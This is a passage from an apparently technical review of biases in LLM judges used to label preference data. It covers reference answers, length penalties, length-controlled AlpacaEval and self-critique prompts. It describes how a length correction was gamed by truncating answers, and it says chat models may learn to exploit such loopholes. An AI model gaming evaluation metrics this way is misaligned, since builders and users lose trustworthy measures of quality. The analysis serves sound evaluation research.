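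The test slightly favors human references, because the annotators saw the same references when they marked the answers. If a reference contained a mistake, the annotators and the judge would probably both have followed it, and the test would have counted their shared error as agreement.

Krumdick and colleagues also report that human references reduced self-preference, which is more direct evidence about bias than a rise in accuracy. A good reference could make up for a weak judge. With better references, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with people more closely than GPT-4o did with model-written ones.

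The obstacle to using reference answers is the time it takes to write them. Each of the finance questions took about an hour to create. At that rate, one person would need about thirty working years to cover the roughly 60,000 prompts in UltraFeedback, although most of those prompts are probably easier and only the answers would need to be written.

### When the judge writes the reference

A simple calculation shows how a judge's own reference could produce family preference without any fondness for a familiar style. Suppose that one candidate is right and the other wrong. The judge picks the one that matches its reference, or guesses if neither does. Let $p$ be the chance that the judge's reference is right, and $m$ the chance that a wrong reference makes the same mistake as the wrong candidate. The judge then picks the right candidate with probability

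$$p + (1-p)\,\frac{1-m}{2}$$

When a judge with $p = 0.6$ is wrong, it might share its mistake with an unrelated model only 20% of the time ($m = 0.2$), and that model's wrong answers would win 24% of their comparisons. It might share its mistake with a model from its own family 60% of the time ($m = 0.6$), and that model's wrong answers would win 32%. These values of $m$ are invented, but models trained on similar data probably do share more mistakes. A correct human reference sets $p$ to 1, which removes the difference. This may partly explain why human references reduced self-preference.

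*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested self-written references with 11 judges, which marked single answers as correct or incorrect. On MMLU-Pro, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions, a self-written reference worked better than ordinary step-by-step reasoning for judges that could answer more than about half of the questions themselves. Lin and colleagues expect the threshold to differ on other data.

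Seeing its own answer helps a judge, because judges are too lenient without one. Llama 3.1 405B marked MMLU-Pro answers as correct 20 percentage points more often than they were. Even on questions it had answered correctly, it scored only about 60% at recognising other models' wrong answers. GPT-4 had the same trouble with the mathematics questions. A judge can apparently solve a problem and still accept a wrong solution to it, and having its own solution in the prompt makes the disagreement harder to overlook.

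When judges wrote their own reference answers, their verdicts depended more on whether they could answer the question. Lin and colleagues measured the correlation between answering a question correctly and judging it correctly, controlling for whether the candidate was right. For Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU-Pro, it rose from 0.28 to 0.57. They see this as useful because a builder could choose a judge by how well it answers questions. But the correlation would also rise if the judge got worse on the questions it can't answer. They acknowledge that a judge may reject a correct answer because it doesn't match the judge's own wrong one. In preference data, the judge would repeat that mistake whenever the subject came up, and the chat model would learn the mistake.

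### When the judge knows better, or thinks it does

To test whether judges follow the reference they are given, *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaces the correct reference with a different answer. The judges are told to grade against the reference, so they should accept a candidate that matches the replacement. Instead, they often relied on what they had learned in training, and they did so more often when the fact was widely known.

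That offers some protection to a builder whose references contain mistakes, at least about well-known facts. But a judge that has learned a popular misconception may also overrule a correct reference, and that is when the reference is most needed. Krumdick and colleagues' judges mostly accepted correction, but many of the questions required a calculation. A model is unlikely to have memorised the rental expense on a particular set of telephones, so it has no remembered answer that could conflict with the reference.

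### Answers with no single right version

Most prompts in preference data don't have an answer that a judge can easily check. Shi, Liu and colleagues (a different team from Shi and Ma, who studied position bias) tested references on this kind of prompt in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026). They collected 1,385 pairs with human labels from five datasets. Two were the natural and adversarial parts of LLMBar, and the others covered conversation, summaries written to detailed instructions, and general instruction-following. GPT-4o wrote the references, and 11 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters judged each pair in both orders. The table shows accuracy averaged over the two orders, the datasets and the judges.

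| Prompt | Who wrote the reference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | no reference | 72.3% |
| Older reference prompt | the judge | 73.3% |
| Older reference prompt | GPT-4o | 74.0% |
| RefMatch | GPT-4o | 77.7% |
| RefEval | GPT-4o | 79.1% |

The older prompt includes the reference but gives the judge almost no guidance on using it. *RefEval* describes the reference as effective and factually correct. It tells the judge to check the candidates' facts against it, work out what makes it a good response, and then compare how closely each candidate matches it. *RefMatch* tells the judge to identify the parts that matter for the instruction and then decide which candidate is more similar to the reference.

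Replacing the judge's own reference with GPT-4o's added 0.7 points under the older prompt. Keeping GPT-4o's reference and switching to the RefEval prompt added 5.1. The instructions for using a reference therefore seem to matter more than which model wrote it, although some of the gain comes from RefEval's additional instruction to prefer brief answers.

Weak judges gained the most from reference answers. Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 60.1% with the plain prompt to 77.5% with RefEval, while Llama-3.1-70B's rose from 85.2% to 85.9%. GPT-4o, judging with its own references, went from 86.9% to 87.6%, but RefMatch lowered its accuracy to 84.6%. A judge that can already tell good answers from bad ones does better using its own judgement than relying on similarity to a single example.

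The judge was nearly as accurate with references from weaker models. On four of the datasets, Llama-3.1-70B was 85.6% accurate with references from GPT-4o, 85.0% with references from the smaller Mistral-Nemo-12B, and 83.4% with references from Tulu-2-7B, which is a tenth of the judge's size. It is unclear whether the Tulu-2-7B references helped, because Shi and colleagues give the judge's accuracy without a reference as 83.2% in one place and 80.3% in another.

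They also tried references improved by a human expert, but the result is hard to interpret because of how they chose the pairs. They picked 23 adversarial pairs that GPT-4o had judged wrongly with its own references, and the expert improved those references without seeing the candidates. GPT-4o's accuracy on the 319 adversarial pairs then rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, a gain of about five pairs. But GPT-4o had got all 23 wrong, so changing their references could hardly have lowered its score. Three other judges improved by nearly 2 percentage points each, which is somewhat better evidence, though they had probably made many of the same mistakes.

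### Why agreement between judges proves little

RefEval also made the 11 judges agree more often. On average, two judges picked the same answer on 81.4% of pairs, up from 76.6%. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the reference gives the judges common ground and makes their decisions less variable. But higher agreement doesn't show that the judges are less biased, because they would also agree perfectly if they shared a bias, such as always picking the answer closer to the reference in length.

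More accurate judges agree more anyway, because there is only one right verdict on each pair. When two judges agree, they are either both right or both wrong. If $g$ is how often they agree and $a$ is their average accuracy, the share of pairs on which both are wrong is

$$\frac{1 + g - 2a}{2}$$

The judges in the 76.6% comparison used a version of the prompt without a reference and were 73.7% accurate, so two of them were both wrong on about 14.6% of pairs. With RefEval this fell to 11.6%, but only in proportion to the judges' overall error rate. In both cases, when one judge was wrong, another was also wrong about 55% of the time.

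These figures imply a correlation between the judges' errors of roughly 0.40 without the reference and 0.44 with it. By the earlier formula for panels, the 11 judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes without the reference and 2.1 with it, so the reference made each judge better but did not make the panel more diverse.

### The taste of the reference's author

When a question has a right answer, a candidate that gives the same answer as a correct reference is also right. For an open-ended prompt, a candidate can also resemble the reference in its length, tone or use of lists. RefMatch's judges looked mainly for similarity to GPT-4o's answer, and they agreed with people on an impressive 77.7% of pairs. But the GPT-4o reference gives a Llama judge a reason to favour GPT models that it wouldn't otherwise have, because their answers will tend to resemble the reference. Excluding GPT judges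 from a panel wouldn't remove this bias if every remaining judge reads a GPT reference.

The effect on length depends on the reference. Suppose a judge penalises each answer by $\lambda$ for every unit that its length differs from the reference's length $\ell_R$. The log-odds that it prefers A, leaving out position, are

$$q_A - q_B - \lambda\,\big(|\ell_A - \ell_R| - |\ell_B - \ell_R|\big)$$

If the reference is longer than both answers, the length term becomes $+\lambda(\ell_A - \ell_B)$, which is ordinary verbosity bias. If the reference is shorter than both, the sign reverses and the judge favours the shorter answer. For the vitamin D question, LLaMA2-70B-Chat's numbered list would be a longer reference than most candidate answers, and Falcon's two sentences would be a shorter one. Using the same model to write every reference would make that model's habits the standard throughout the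 dataset.

Shi and colleagues measured accuracy and agreement but not bias, so the size of these effects is unknown. Their adversarial pairs come closest to a bias test, because the worse answer in each looks better on the surface. Accuracy on these pairs rose from 61.7% to 74.9%, more than on any other dataset, but nearly half of that gain came from prompt changes other than adding a reference. So RefEval seems to reduce judges' bias toward surface polish. It could still increase their bias toward GPT-4o's style, which these pairs wouldn't show because they weren't built around that style.

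A better test would have the judge compare the terse and long versions of Xu and colleagues' Moon answers, once with a terse reference and once with a long one. If its preference changed with the reference, the length bias would be coming from the reference writer's choice of length.

The main reason to use references from several model families is that it should reduce any one model's influence on the judge. Shi and colleagues had each judge repeat its comparison with references from GPT-4o, two Claude models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and took a majority vote. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 81.4% with one reference to 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five. As with a panel, models from families that supplied no reference would still be at a disadvantage.

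### What the trained models learned

Shi and colleagues also trained models on the labels. They had DeepSeek-V3 write a reference for each of 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, which cost about $40. They first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to imitate these references. The model then wrote five new answers to each prompt and judged all ten pairs itself with RefEval. Finally, they used DPO to train it on the best and worst of the five. They did the same with a version of Qwen2.5-7B.

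They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks on which a GPT judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. Llama scored 53.9 and 42.2 after imitation alone, and 73.1 and 58.7 after DPO with RefEval. With DPO on labels from the same judge without references, it scored 67.5 and 53.8. Judging by these GPT-assigned scores, the references improved the labels as well as serving as examples to copy, but no people compared the trained models.

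Llama still improved to 56.4 and 52.1 on these benchmarks when Shi and colleagues replaced the judge with ROUGE, which scores an answer by the words and word pairs it shares with DeepSeek's reference answer. ROUGE can't assess whether an answer is good. Some of the improvement may still be real, since DeepSeek is a much stronger model and its wording reflects its knowledge. But a builder who rewards similarity to one model's answers is partly training another model to imitate it, even if the training data are called preference pairs.

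The results with weaker references are harder to explain. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the references, using them in judging raised Llama's Arena-Hard score from 41.7 to 58.3, a far larger gain than with DeepSeek's references. The Arena-Hard judge was GPT-4o, so one obvious possible explanation is that it favored its own model family. But another OpenAI model judged AlpacaEval, and the gain there was only 1.8 points. Another possible explanation is that Arena-Hard has more coding and mathematics, where references should help most. In the main experiment, both models improved substantially on coding and mathematics, while Qwen gained less on creative tasks.

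## Can a length penalty in the prompt correct a preference for long answers?

A good reference answer costs money, and its own length can sway the judge. An instruction about length in the judge's prompt costs almost nothing and may reduce verbosity bias, but the builder doesn't know how strongly the judge will apply the instruction, or whether the judge favoured length too much without it.

### Early measurements

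Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 as labellers in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*. Their numbers are now out of date, but their method of measuring the bias is still useful.

Saito and colleagues first had the small model Vicuna-7B write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a travel blog post about Hawaii. GPT-4 compared pairs of these answers in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a draw. GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. The pattern varied between prompts, so the researchers warned that correcting verdicts afterwards is hard without knowing the pattern for each prompt.

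The longer blog posts may simply have been better, so they turned to HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations in which people had marked the more helpful of two assistants. Their measure is a difference between two error rates, where an error means disagreeing with the human choice:

$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{people chose the shorter}) - P(\text{error} \mid \text{people chose the longer})$$

This gives the same number as the measure Wei and colleagues used later, which subtracts agreement rates instead. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. With ties excluded, if people had chosen the longer answer in half the pairs, those scores would mean GPT-4 picked the longer answer 66% of the time and GPT-3.5 71%.

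Part of that could be a preference for length that people share. Suppose people and the judge each pick the longer answer 60% of the time, but independently. The judge then disagrees with 60% of the human choices for the shorter answer and 40% of those for the longer one. It scores 0.20, although it prefers the longer answer exactly as often as people do. HH-RLHF has only one human label per pair, so the noise in the labels can't be averaged out. Saito and colleagues point out that the measure also ignores how much longer the longer answer is.

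Other early studies found less bias, or none. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had GPT-3.5-Turbo compare answers from Alpaca-7B without any instruction about length. Over 1,800 comparisons, the answers it preferred averaged 49.0 words and the others 50.2. For human annotators, both averages were 49.5. The prompts covered many kinds of task. Bansal and colleagues had capped the length of the answers, and a judge has little chance to show a preference for length when both answers are about fifty words long.

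In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in several languages, people favoured longer answers slightly more than the model judges did. The judges picked the longer answer about 60% of the time when it was 40 to 100 words longer. A length penalty on that data would probably have moved the judges' labels further from human preferences.

### Three kinds of instruction

The simplest instruction is to ignore length. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) included the sentence "Do not consider conversation length as a factor" in the prompt when GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 compared generated interviews. Both judges slightly disfavoured longer interviews, but they more strongly favoured interviews with longer individual utterances.

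The study concludes that the instruction works, citing earlier evidence that judges naturally favour longer text. The regressions can't establish this because they only cover verdicts given with the instruction in place. They also don't show that the bias moved from long conversations to long utterances. The judges may already have favoured long utterances without it, perhaps with good reason, since a candidate who answers every question in a few words gives a poor interview. A fair test would run the same judges on the same interviews without the instruction.

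The wording of the prompt is also a problem, because the judge ought to consider length when, for example, a user asks for a summary of under 100 words.

A second kind of instruction penalises only needless length. Shi and colleagues' prompt for judging without a reference answer asks for "only a brief effective response without any verbose explanation", unless the user wanted an explanation. This is more sensible, but it works only if the judge can recognise needless words. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini already marked down obvious filler but was misled by filler that looked substantial. A rule against padding might therefore change little on the pairs the judge is most likely to get wrong.

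The third kind is a tie-break, which tells the judge to prefer the shorter answer if the two are equally good. It doesn't change the result when one answer is clearly better. It also doesn't correct a judge that rates the padded answer higher, because it applies only when the judge rates the two answers as equal.

Telling the judge to break ties in favor of the shorter answer can still have a large effect on a dataset. Suppose an unbiased judge calls 30% of pairs ties and splits the rest evenly between longer and shorter answers. With the tie-break, it labels the shorter answer as better in 65% of pairs. That is fine if the builder wants a terser chat model, but the labels no longer reflect quality alone.

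(None of these instructions tells the judge that it has a bias, which is a separate technique.)

### Why a fixed penalty overshoots

Suppose a judge's score for an answer, in log-odds, rises by $c$ for every 100 extra words, beyond what those words are worth. An instruction then subtracts $\lambda$ for every 100 words. The bias that remains is

$$c - \lambda$$

A penalty of $\lambda = 0.4$ exactly cancels the bias of a judge with $c = 0.4$. A judge with $c = -0.1$ leans slightly towards short answers, and the same penalty makes that bias five times as large, at $-0.5$. The table shows how often each judge would pick the longer of two equally good answers.

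| Judge's own bias $c$ | Bias after the penalty | 100 words longer: before | 100 words longer: after | 300 words longer: before | 300 words longer: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 60% | 50% | 77% | 50% |
| −0.1 | −0.5 | 48% | 38% | 43% | 18% |

Both kinds of judge exist. *Judging the Judges* padded answers without adding content and found that a Llama judge favoured the padded versions, while a Claude judge slightly favoured the originals. (These results are on a different scale from $c$.) A length instruction copied from someone else's prompt may therefore be wrong for a builder's own judge, even if it suited the original one.

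The same thing can happen in a panel. Averaging the log-odds of the two judges in the table partly cancels their biases, leaving a bias of $+0.15$. Giving both judges the same instruction changes this to $-0.25$, so the panel is less biased without it.

A judge's $c$ may also vary by task. Saito and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 preferred shorter summaries when it scored them one at a time for faithfulness and coverage, although it favoured longer creative writing in their own test. Suppose a judge has $c = 0.6$ on creative prompts and $c = 0.2$ on factual ones, in equal numbers. A penalty of 0.4 brings the average bias to zero, but the judge still favours long stories and now favours short explanations, and a test that pooled all the prompts would not detect either bias.

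All of this assumes that the builder can choose $\lambda$, but an instruction in the prompt doesn't set its value. The word "brief" might have no effect on one judge and a large effect on another. A judge might also treat the instruction as a threshold, marking down every answer over a few paragraphs and ignoring differences in length among shorter ones.

The builder can measure the instruction's effect using pairs that have the same content at two lengths. Suppose the long versions have 100 extra words, and the judge picks them 60% of the time without the instruction and 45% with it, averaged over both orders. The log-odds of picking the long version fall from about $0.4$ to $-0.2$, so on these pairs the instruction applies a penalty of $\lambda \approx 0.6$. This overcorrects, since the judge now favors the short versions. Verdicts on ordinary pairs can't replace this test because they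 don't separate a bonus for length from real quality.

The builder should also include shortened answers in the test, because the instruction may have made the judge prefer short answers rather than ignore padding.

### A prompt that asks for brevity

Shi and colleagues' experiments on reference answers also compare two prompts without references. One is the older plain prompt from LLMBar. The other is their own, which has the rule about verbose explanations and also tells the judge to check facts. The table gives accuracy against human labels on two of their five datasets.

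| Judges | Adversarial pairs, older prompt | Adversarial pairs, new prompt | MT-Bench, older prompt | MT-Bench, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 open models | 61.7% | 67.8% | 74.6% | 70.9% |
| Open models up to 9B parameters | 56.8% | 65.2% | 71.8% | 67.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B | 73.5% | 75.6% | 82.4% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 85.4% | 79.8% | 78.8% |

The new prompt helped when the worse answer had been designed to look good, but hurt on ordinary conversations. Xu and colleagues' length correction had similarly mixed results. The weak judges had the largest gains and losses, while GPT-4o hardly changed.

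This isn't a clean test of the length rule. The new prompt also adds the fact check, which could explain some of the gain. The older prompt probably had a length rule too, since its version for scoring single answers bars "more/less than what the instruction asks for". That version also lists "level of detail" as a factor to consider, and the new prompt doesn't, so the change may partly come from removing a reason to reward long answers.

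Some of the gain may be unrelated to length. Mistral-7B's average over the five datasets rose from 47.0% to 61.2%. Its original score was worse than chance for a choice between two answers, so the new prompt may have fixed a more basic problem. Differences of a point or two deserve little weight, because the published scores for individual judges average 75.8% with the new prompt, while the figure for the whole group is 73.7%. The loss on MT-Bench is about seven pairs out of 200 for the average judge.

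On another dataset, HREF, the new prompt raised accuracy from 72.0% to 75.4%, which suggests that the kind of task matters. Shi and colleagues used HREF's prompts for classification, extraction, rewriting, generation and questions about a given text. Many of these prompts have a short correct answer, so a rule favouring short answers rarely does harm.

Results from a third prompt in the same experiments show that the mention of verbosity predicts little about how judges will score. HREF's own prompt includes a warning that AI responses are "often verbose or repetitive". The 11 judges using it scored only 54.0% on the adversarial pairs, well below their score with the older prompt, but 76.5% on MT-Bench, higher than with either of the other prompts. The HREF prompt also includes a question about which answer the judge prefers aesthetically, which probably favours the polished but wrong answers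 in the adversarial set.

### Correcting the verdicts afterwards

A builder can also correct for length after collecting the verdicts, without changing the prompt. The size of the penalty is then a number that the builder can see and adjust. Changing an instruction in the prompt means collecting the verdicts again, and Shi and colleagues needed 600,000 of them to train one model.

The best-known correction of this kind belongs to AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted this formula to the judge's verdicts:

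$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\!\big(\tfrac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here $m$ is the model and $b$ is the baseline. The $\theta$ terms are their general quality, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of prompt $x$, which can affect the two models differently (the $\psi$ terms). In the length term, $\phi$ is the strength of the effect, $\ell_m - \ell_b$ is the difference in length, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. Because $\tanh$ levels off, a gap of two standard deviations counts for only about a quarter more than a gap of one. After fitting the formula, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate.

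Before the correction, a developer could raise a model's score just by asking it to write more. The baseline, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, won 64.3% of the time against its own ordinary answers when told to give as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when told to be concise. With the correction, these rates became 51.6% and 41.9%. The concise answers still lost more often than they won, which may be the right result, since shortening an answer can remove useful content.

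The correction also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models and the human ranking on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. People on Chatbot Arena like long answers too, so the improvement suggests that the judge liked them more than people did. The p-value for the improvement was 0.07, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

Some models that fell in the corrected ranking had been trained on automatic preference labels. Snorkel's Mistral model, trained with DPO on labels from a small preference model called PairRM, wrote answers 28% longer than the baseline's and dropped eight places. An older GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose twenty places. Dubois and colleagues think that open models had exploited the benchmark's length bias.

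The formula can estimate $\phi$ only because it assumes that, apart from the difficulty term, a model's quality relative to the baseline is the same on every prompt. If a model wins more often on the prompts where it writes more, the formula attributes the extra wins to length, even when the question needed a longer answer. A model that gives a full worked solution to a hard problem and a short reply to an easy one could therefore lose credit for the answers in which the extra length was useful.

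Correcting for length also creates a way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues took GPT-4's answers and cut them to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The formula attributed the resulting losses to length, and predicted that the model would do well if its answers were longer. The win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of $\phi$ reduced this to 12.2%, with almost no effect on models whose answers had not been manipulated. Dubois and colleagues also tested two simpler corrections. A *length-balanced* win rate averages the results from prompts where the model's answer was longer and prompts where it was shorter, giving each group equal weight. A *length-normalised* win rate is the original win rate divided by a function of the average difference in length.

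| Correction | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Change in win rate when told to write more or less | Points gained by cutting answers short |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The third column is the standard deviation of the win rate across the concise, ordinary and detailed prompts, relative to the size of the win rate. The length-balanced rate fails so badly because an attacker can leave only a few good answers in one of the two groups, and those few then count for half the score. Training that rewards a corrected score can lead a chat model to exploit such loopholes without anyone intending it.

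Dubois and colleagues tested their method only on a benchmark and left its use in preference training to others. A builder could correct the label for a single pair by subtracting the length term from the judge's log-odds. If the judge gives the longer answer a 70% chance of being better, its log-odds are about 0.85. A length term of 0.6 would lower the label to 56%, and a term of 1.0 would lower it to 46%, reversing the preference. An error in $\phi$ that barely changes a model's rank could therefore flip many labels on close pairs.

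*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* makes a similar correction to the scores of reward models. It subtracts from each answer's reward the average reward of answers of about the same length. This raised the RewardBench scores of 33 reward models by an average of 3.11. The same calculation would work for a judge that scores answers one at a time.

But if 500-word answers average 7 out of 10 and 100-word answers average 5, the method treats the whole two-point gap as bias. It therefore removes credit for what *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* calls information mass, as well as credit for padding. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* also reports better length-controlled win rates for chat models trained with the corrected rewards, but this is weaker support than it seems because the benchmark itself corrects for length.

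### Choosing pairs by length

Other corrections change which pairs enter the dataset without changing the judge's scores. One is a *length margin*, which turns a narrow win into a tie if the winning answer is much longer, so the pair usually drops out of the data. Benchmarks also use length penalties. The leaderboard of *WildBench* (2024), a benchmark built from real users' requests, lets readers set the penalty.

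Requiring the longer answer to win by a margin can create a bias where there was none, because the rule works in only one direction. Suppose an unbiased judge labels 400 pairs with a large difference in length, and the longer answer wins 200 of them. If half of those wins are narrow, the rule removes 100 pairs, and the shorter answer now wins 200 of the remaining 300, or 67%. The data loses good long answers that were only a little better, such as one that adds a useful caveat to an otherwise identical reply.

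A builder with several answers to each prompt can apply *length-aware selection*, taking the shortest answer whose score is close to the best. Suppose the judge gives 9.0 to a 600-word answer and 8.7 to a 250-word answer. If the builder accepts anything within 0.5 of the top score, the shorter answer is chosen. This is correct if the judge's scores include a bonus of 0.1 for every 100 words, because without the bonus the scores would be 8.40 and 8.45. If the judge has no length bias, the builder has passed over the better answer. The tolerance plays the same role as $\lambda$ in the prompt and can also overcorrect, but the chosen answer can never score more than 0.5 below the best.

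A *cap*, like the LLM-jp-4 developers' limit of 1.5 on the length ratio, removes any pair in which the lengths differ too much. For the vitamin D question, such a cap would almost certainly exclude a pair made of Falcon's two sentences and LLaMA2-70B-Chat's numbered list. It also removes pairs in which a complete answer beats a truncated one, a thorough answer beats an evasive one, or a short, direct answer beats a rambling one. Pairs of the last kind would best teach a chat model to be concise, so removing them can weaken the training the builder intended.

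Sampling both answers from one model avoids some large length gaps without discarding any data. *JudgeBench* (2024) did this for its 350 test pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answers averaged 562 tokens and the incorrect ones 561, so a judge that always picked the longer answer would have had no obvious advantage. But many of those questions came from tests with checkable answers, and on Saito and colleagues' creative prompts, answers from a single model still varied enough in length for GPT-4 to show a strong preference for longer ones.

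Corrections also add up, so several that might each look cautious can overshoot together. If a judge has $c = 0.4$, an instruction worth 0.3 leaves a bias of 0.1 towards long answers. Subtracting another 0.3 from the judge's log-odds leaves $-0.2$, a bias towards short answers, and a length margin would then remove some of the long answers that still won. The builder would only find the overshoot by testing the final labels on pairs where the longer answer is known to be better.

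## Can a judge be prompted or trained to correct its own biases?

A length penalty specifies what the judge should prefer, whereas a *bias warning* describes a habit, such as favouring long answers, and instructs the judge to avoid it. In a *self-critique*, the judge gives a verdict, checks it for bias, and then decides again. Neither a warning nor a self-critique requires training, but both depend on the judge detecting its own bias.

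Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested both methods on three judges: Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b (the judge behind LLM-jp-4) and Gemma 4 26B A4B, a smaller open model. They also tested an outside critic, the Reasoning-based Bias Detector, which Yang, Bao and colleagues had introduced in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025). (This is a different team from Yang and Hu, who measured self-preference.)

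### Warning, self-critique and outside critic

The tests covered seven biases, with 500 items for each. The items for verbosity, position, *bandwagon bias* (siding with a claimed majority) and *sentiment bias* (favouring a cheerful tone) came from Yang and colleagues. For the other three, Yin and colleagues had a model rewrite wrong answers to add invented citations, confident phrasing or professional formatting, and make the right answers plainer or more hesitant. In one item, the question is what happens if you leave your phone charging past 100%. The right answer is that nothing in particular happens, and the wrong one says that phones die, citing an invented 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al."

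The table averages the published scores over the three judges. The position row gives position consistency, and the others give accuracy.

| Bias | No correction | Warning | Self-critique | Outside critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 88.5% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| Position | 83.7% | 85.3% | 85.9% | 72.9% |
| Bandwagon | 91.3% | 93.9% | 95.5% | 93.5% |
| Sentiment | 83.8% | 86.0% | 87.2% | 86.0% |
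| Invented citations | 67.0% | 82.7% | 77.5% | 73.5% |
| Confident phrasing | 94.7% | 97.1% | 97.3% | 94.0% |
| Formatting | 94.7% | 94.1% | 97.1% | 92.5% |

On mathematics questions where the right answer was a bare number and the wrong one a worked solution, warning the judge about verbosity barely changed its accuracy. Accuracy went from 94.0% to 95.2% for Claude, from 95.0% to 94.4% for gpt-oss, and from 76.4% to 75.4% for Gemma. Self-critique raised it to 98.6%, 95.8% and 91.6%, respectively. The first prompt told the judge not to explain its choice, whereas the critique had it reason step by step, so Gemma's gain may come partly from having room to check the arithmetic. A control in which the judge checked its answer, with no mention of bias, would show how much of the gain came from checking alone.

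For invented citations, the warning instead helped more than self-critique. The warning raised Claude's accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6% and Gemma's from 51.0% to 74.8%, while self-critique raised them to only 84.4% and 65.6%. For gpt-oss, the two methods were almost equal, at 82.8% with the warning and 82.4% with self-critique.

Yin and colleagues traced the difference for Claude to errors that self-critique did not fix. Claude had got 106 of the 500 pairs wrong. Self-critique fixed 28 of them and the warning fixed 62. Typically, Claude recognised in its critique that the citation was invented and the claim false, but still found no bias in its choice, because the wrong answer was relevant to the question. In one case the question asked what link Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism had confirmed. Claude noted that the paper was fraudulent, then defended choosing the answer that cited it because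 that answer addressed the question more directly. Yin and colleagues conclude that a warning makes the judge discount the citation before it forms a verdict, whereas in a critique the judge has to work out afterwards why it chose as it did.

The wording of the prompts may also matter. The critique prompt told the judge to report bias only on "clear, specific evidence" and to treat ambiguous cases as unbiased, which would leave many errors in place. Besides mentioning citations, the warning prompt asked for the answer that was "factually correct and truthful" and added that a casual or unsure answer could still be right, which comes close to describing how the researchers had built the pairs.

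### How consistent the gains were

Self-critique raised the score in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. The exception was gpt-oss's position consistency, which fell from 80.0% to 78.2%. Some of the gains are tiny, such as Claude's rise from 99.0% to 99.4% on confident phrasing, which is two items. Yin and colleagues also report 91.2%, 91.8% and 92.6% for Claude's position consistency after essentially the same self-critique, so a difference of a point or so could be noise. The fall for gpt-oss is only slightly larger than that. The overall pattern is still hard to attribute to chance.

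They also describe the warning's improvements as consistent, but it raised the score in only 13 combinations and lowered it in 7. Claude's position consistency fell from 87.4% to 85.6%. The warning described position bias as a preference for the first answer and told the judge to reconsider if it was leaning towards that answer. This could worsen the bias of a judge that favours the second answer, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in *BayesJudge*. Claude Opus 4.6 may not share that preference, but a builder should check which position a judge favours before writing the warning.

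A judge might also be reluctant to criticise its own verdict. Yin and colleagues tested this by telling Claude that the verdict under review was either its own or another model's, changing nothing else. The scores differed by at most 0.8 points. The critique prompt included the chosen option but no earlier reasoning, so Claude had no text to recognise.

### When the critique does not name the bias

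In the main experiment, the critique prompt named the bias the researchers had planted. A dataset builder usually doesn't know which bias affected a particular verdict, so Yin and colleagues tried two other prompts with Claude. A generic one asked about "any systematic bias", and the other defined all seven biases without saying which applied.

| Bias | No critique | Named bias | Generic | All seven listed |
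|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 94.0% | 98.6% | 94.8% | 97.8% |
| Position | 87.4% | 92.6% | 93.2% | 90.2% |
| Bandwagon | 95.4% | 97.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Sentiment | 86.4% | 89.8% | 90.2% | 89.8% |
| Invented citations | 78.8% | 84.4% | 80.8% | 84.4% |
| Confident phrasing | 99.0% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Formatting | 97.6% | 98.4% | 97.4% | 97.4% |

Yin and colleagues call the generic critique nearly as effective as the named one, which is true for position and sentiment. For verbosity, though, the generic critique kept less than a fifth of the named critique's gain, and for invented citations about a third. Averaged over all seven rows, the named critique gained 3.1 points, the list 2.1 and the generic prompt 1.8. Listing the likely biases seems the safer choice, though it makes the prompt longer.

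### What planted biases leave out

Except in the position test, the planted feature in these pairs always favours the wrong answer. A judge could get every citation pair right by automatically rejecting any answer with a citation, and every verbosity pair right by always choosing the shorter answer. The scores don't show whether a judge ignores citations or has learned to count them against an answer. Adding pairs in which the better answer has the citation would distinguish the two.

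Yin and colleagues also did not test the corrected judges on ordinary labelled pairs, so they could have missed a drop in agreement with people. The position and bandwagon sets came from Chatbot Arena conversations, but the other five used questions with clear right answers. Yin and colleagues say it is not yet known whether their findings on the three new biases carry over to creative writing or open-ended conversation, both of which are common in most preference data. Self-critique also takes more computation, because each pair requires three model calls, one of which generates written reasoning.

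### A critic trained on biased verdicts

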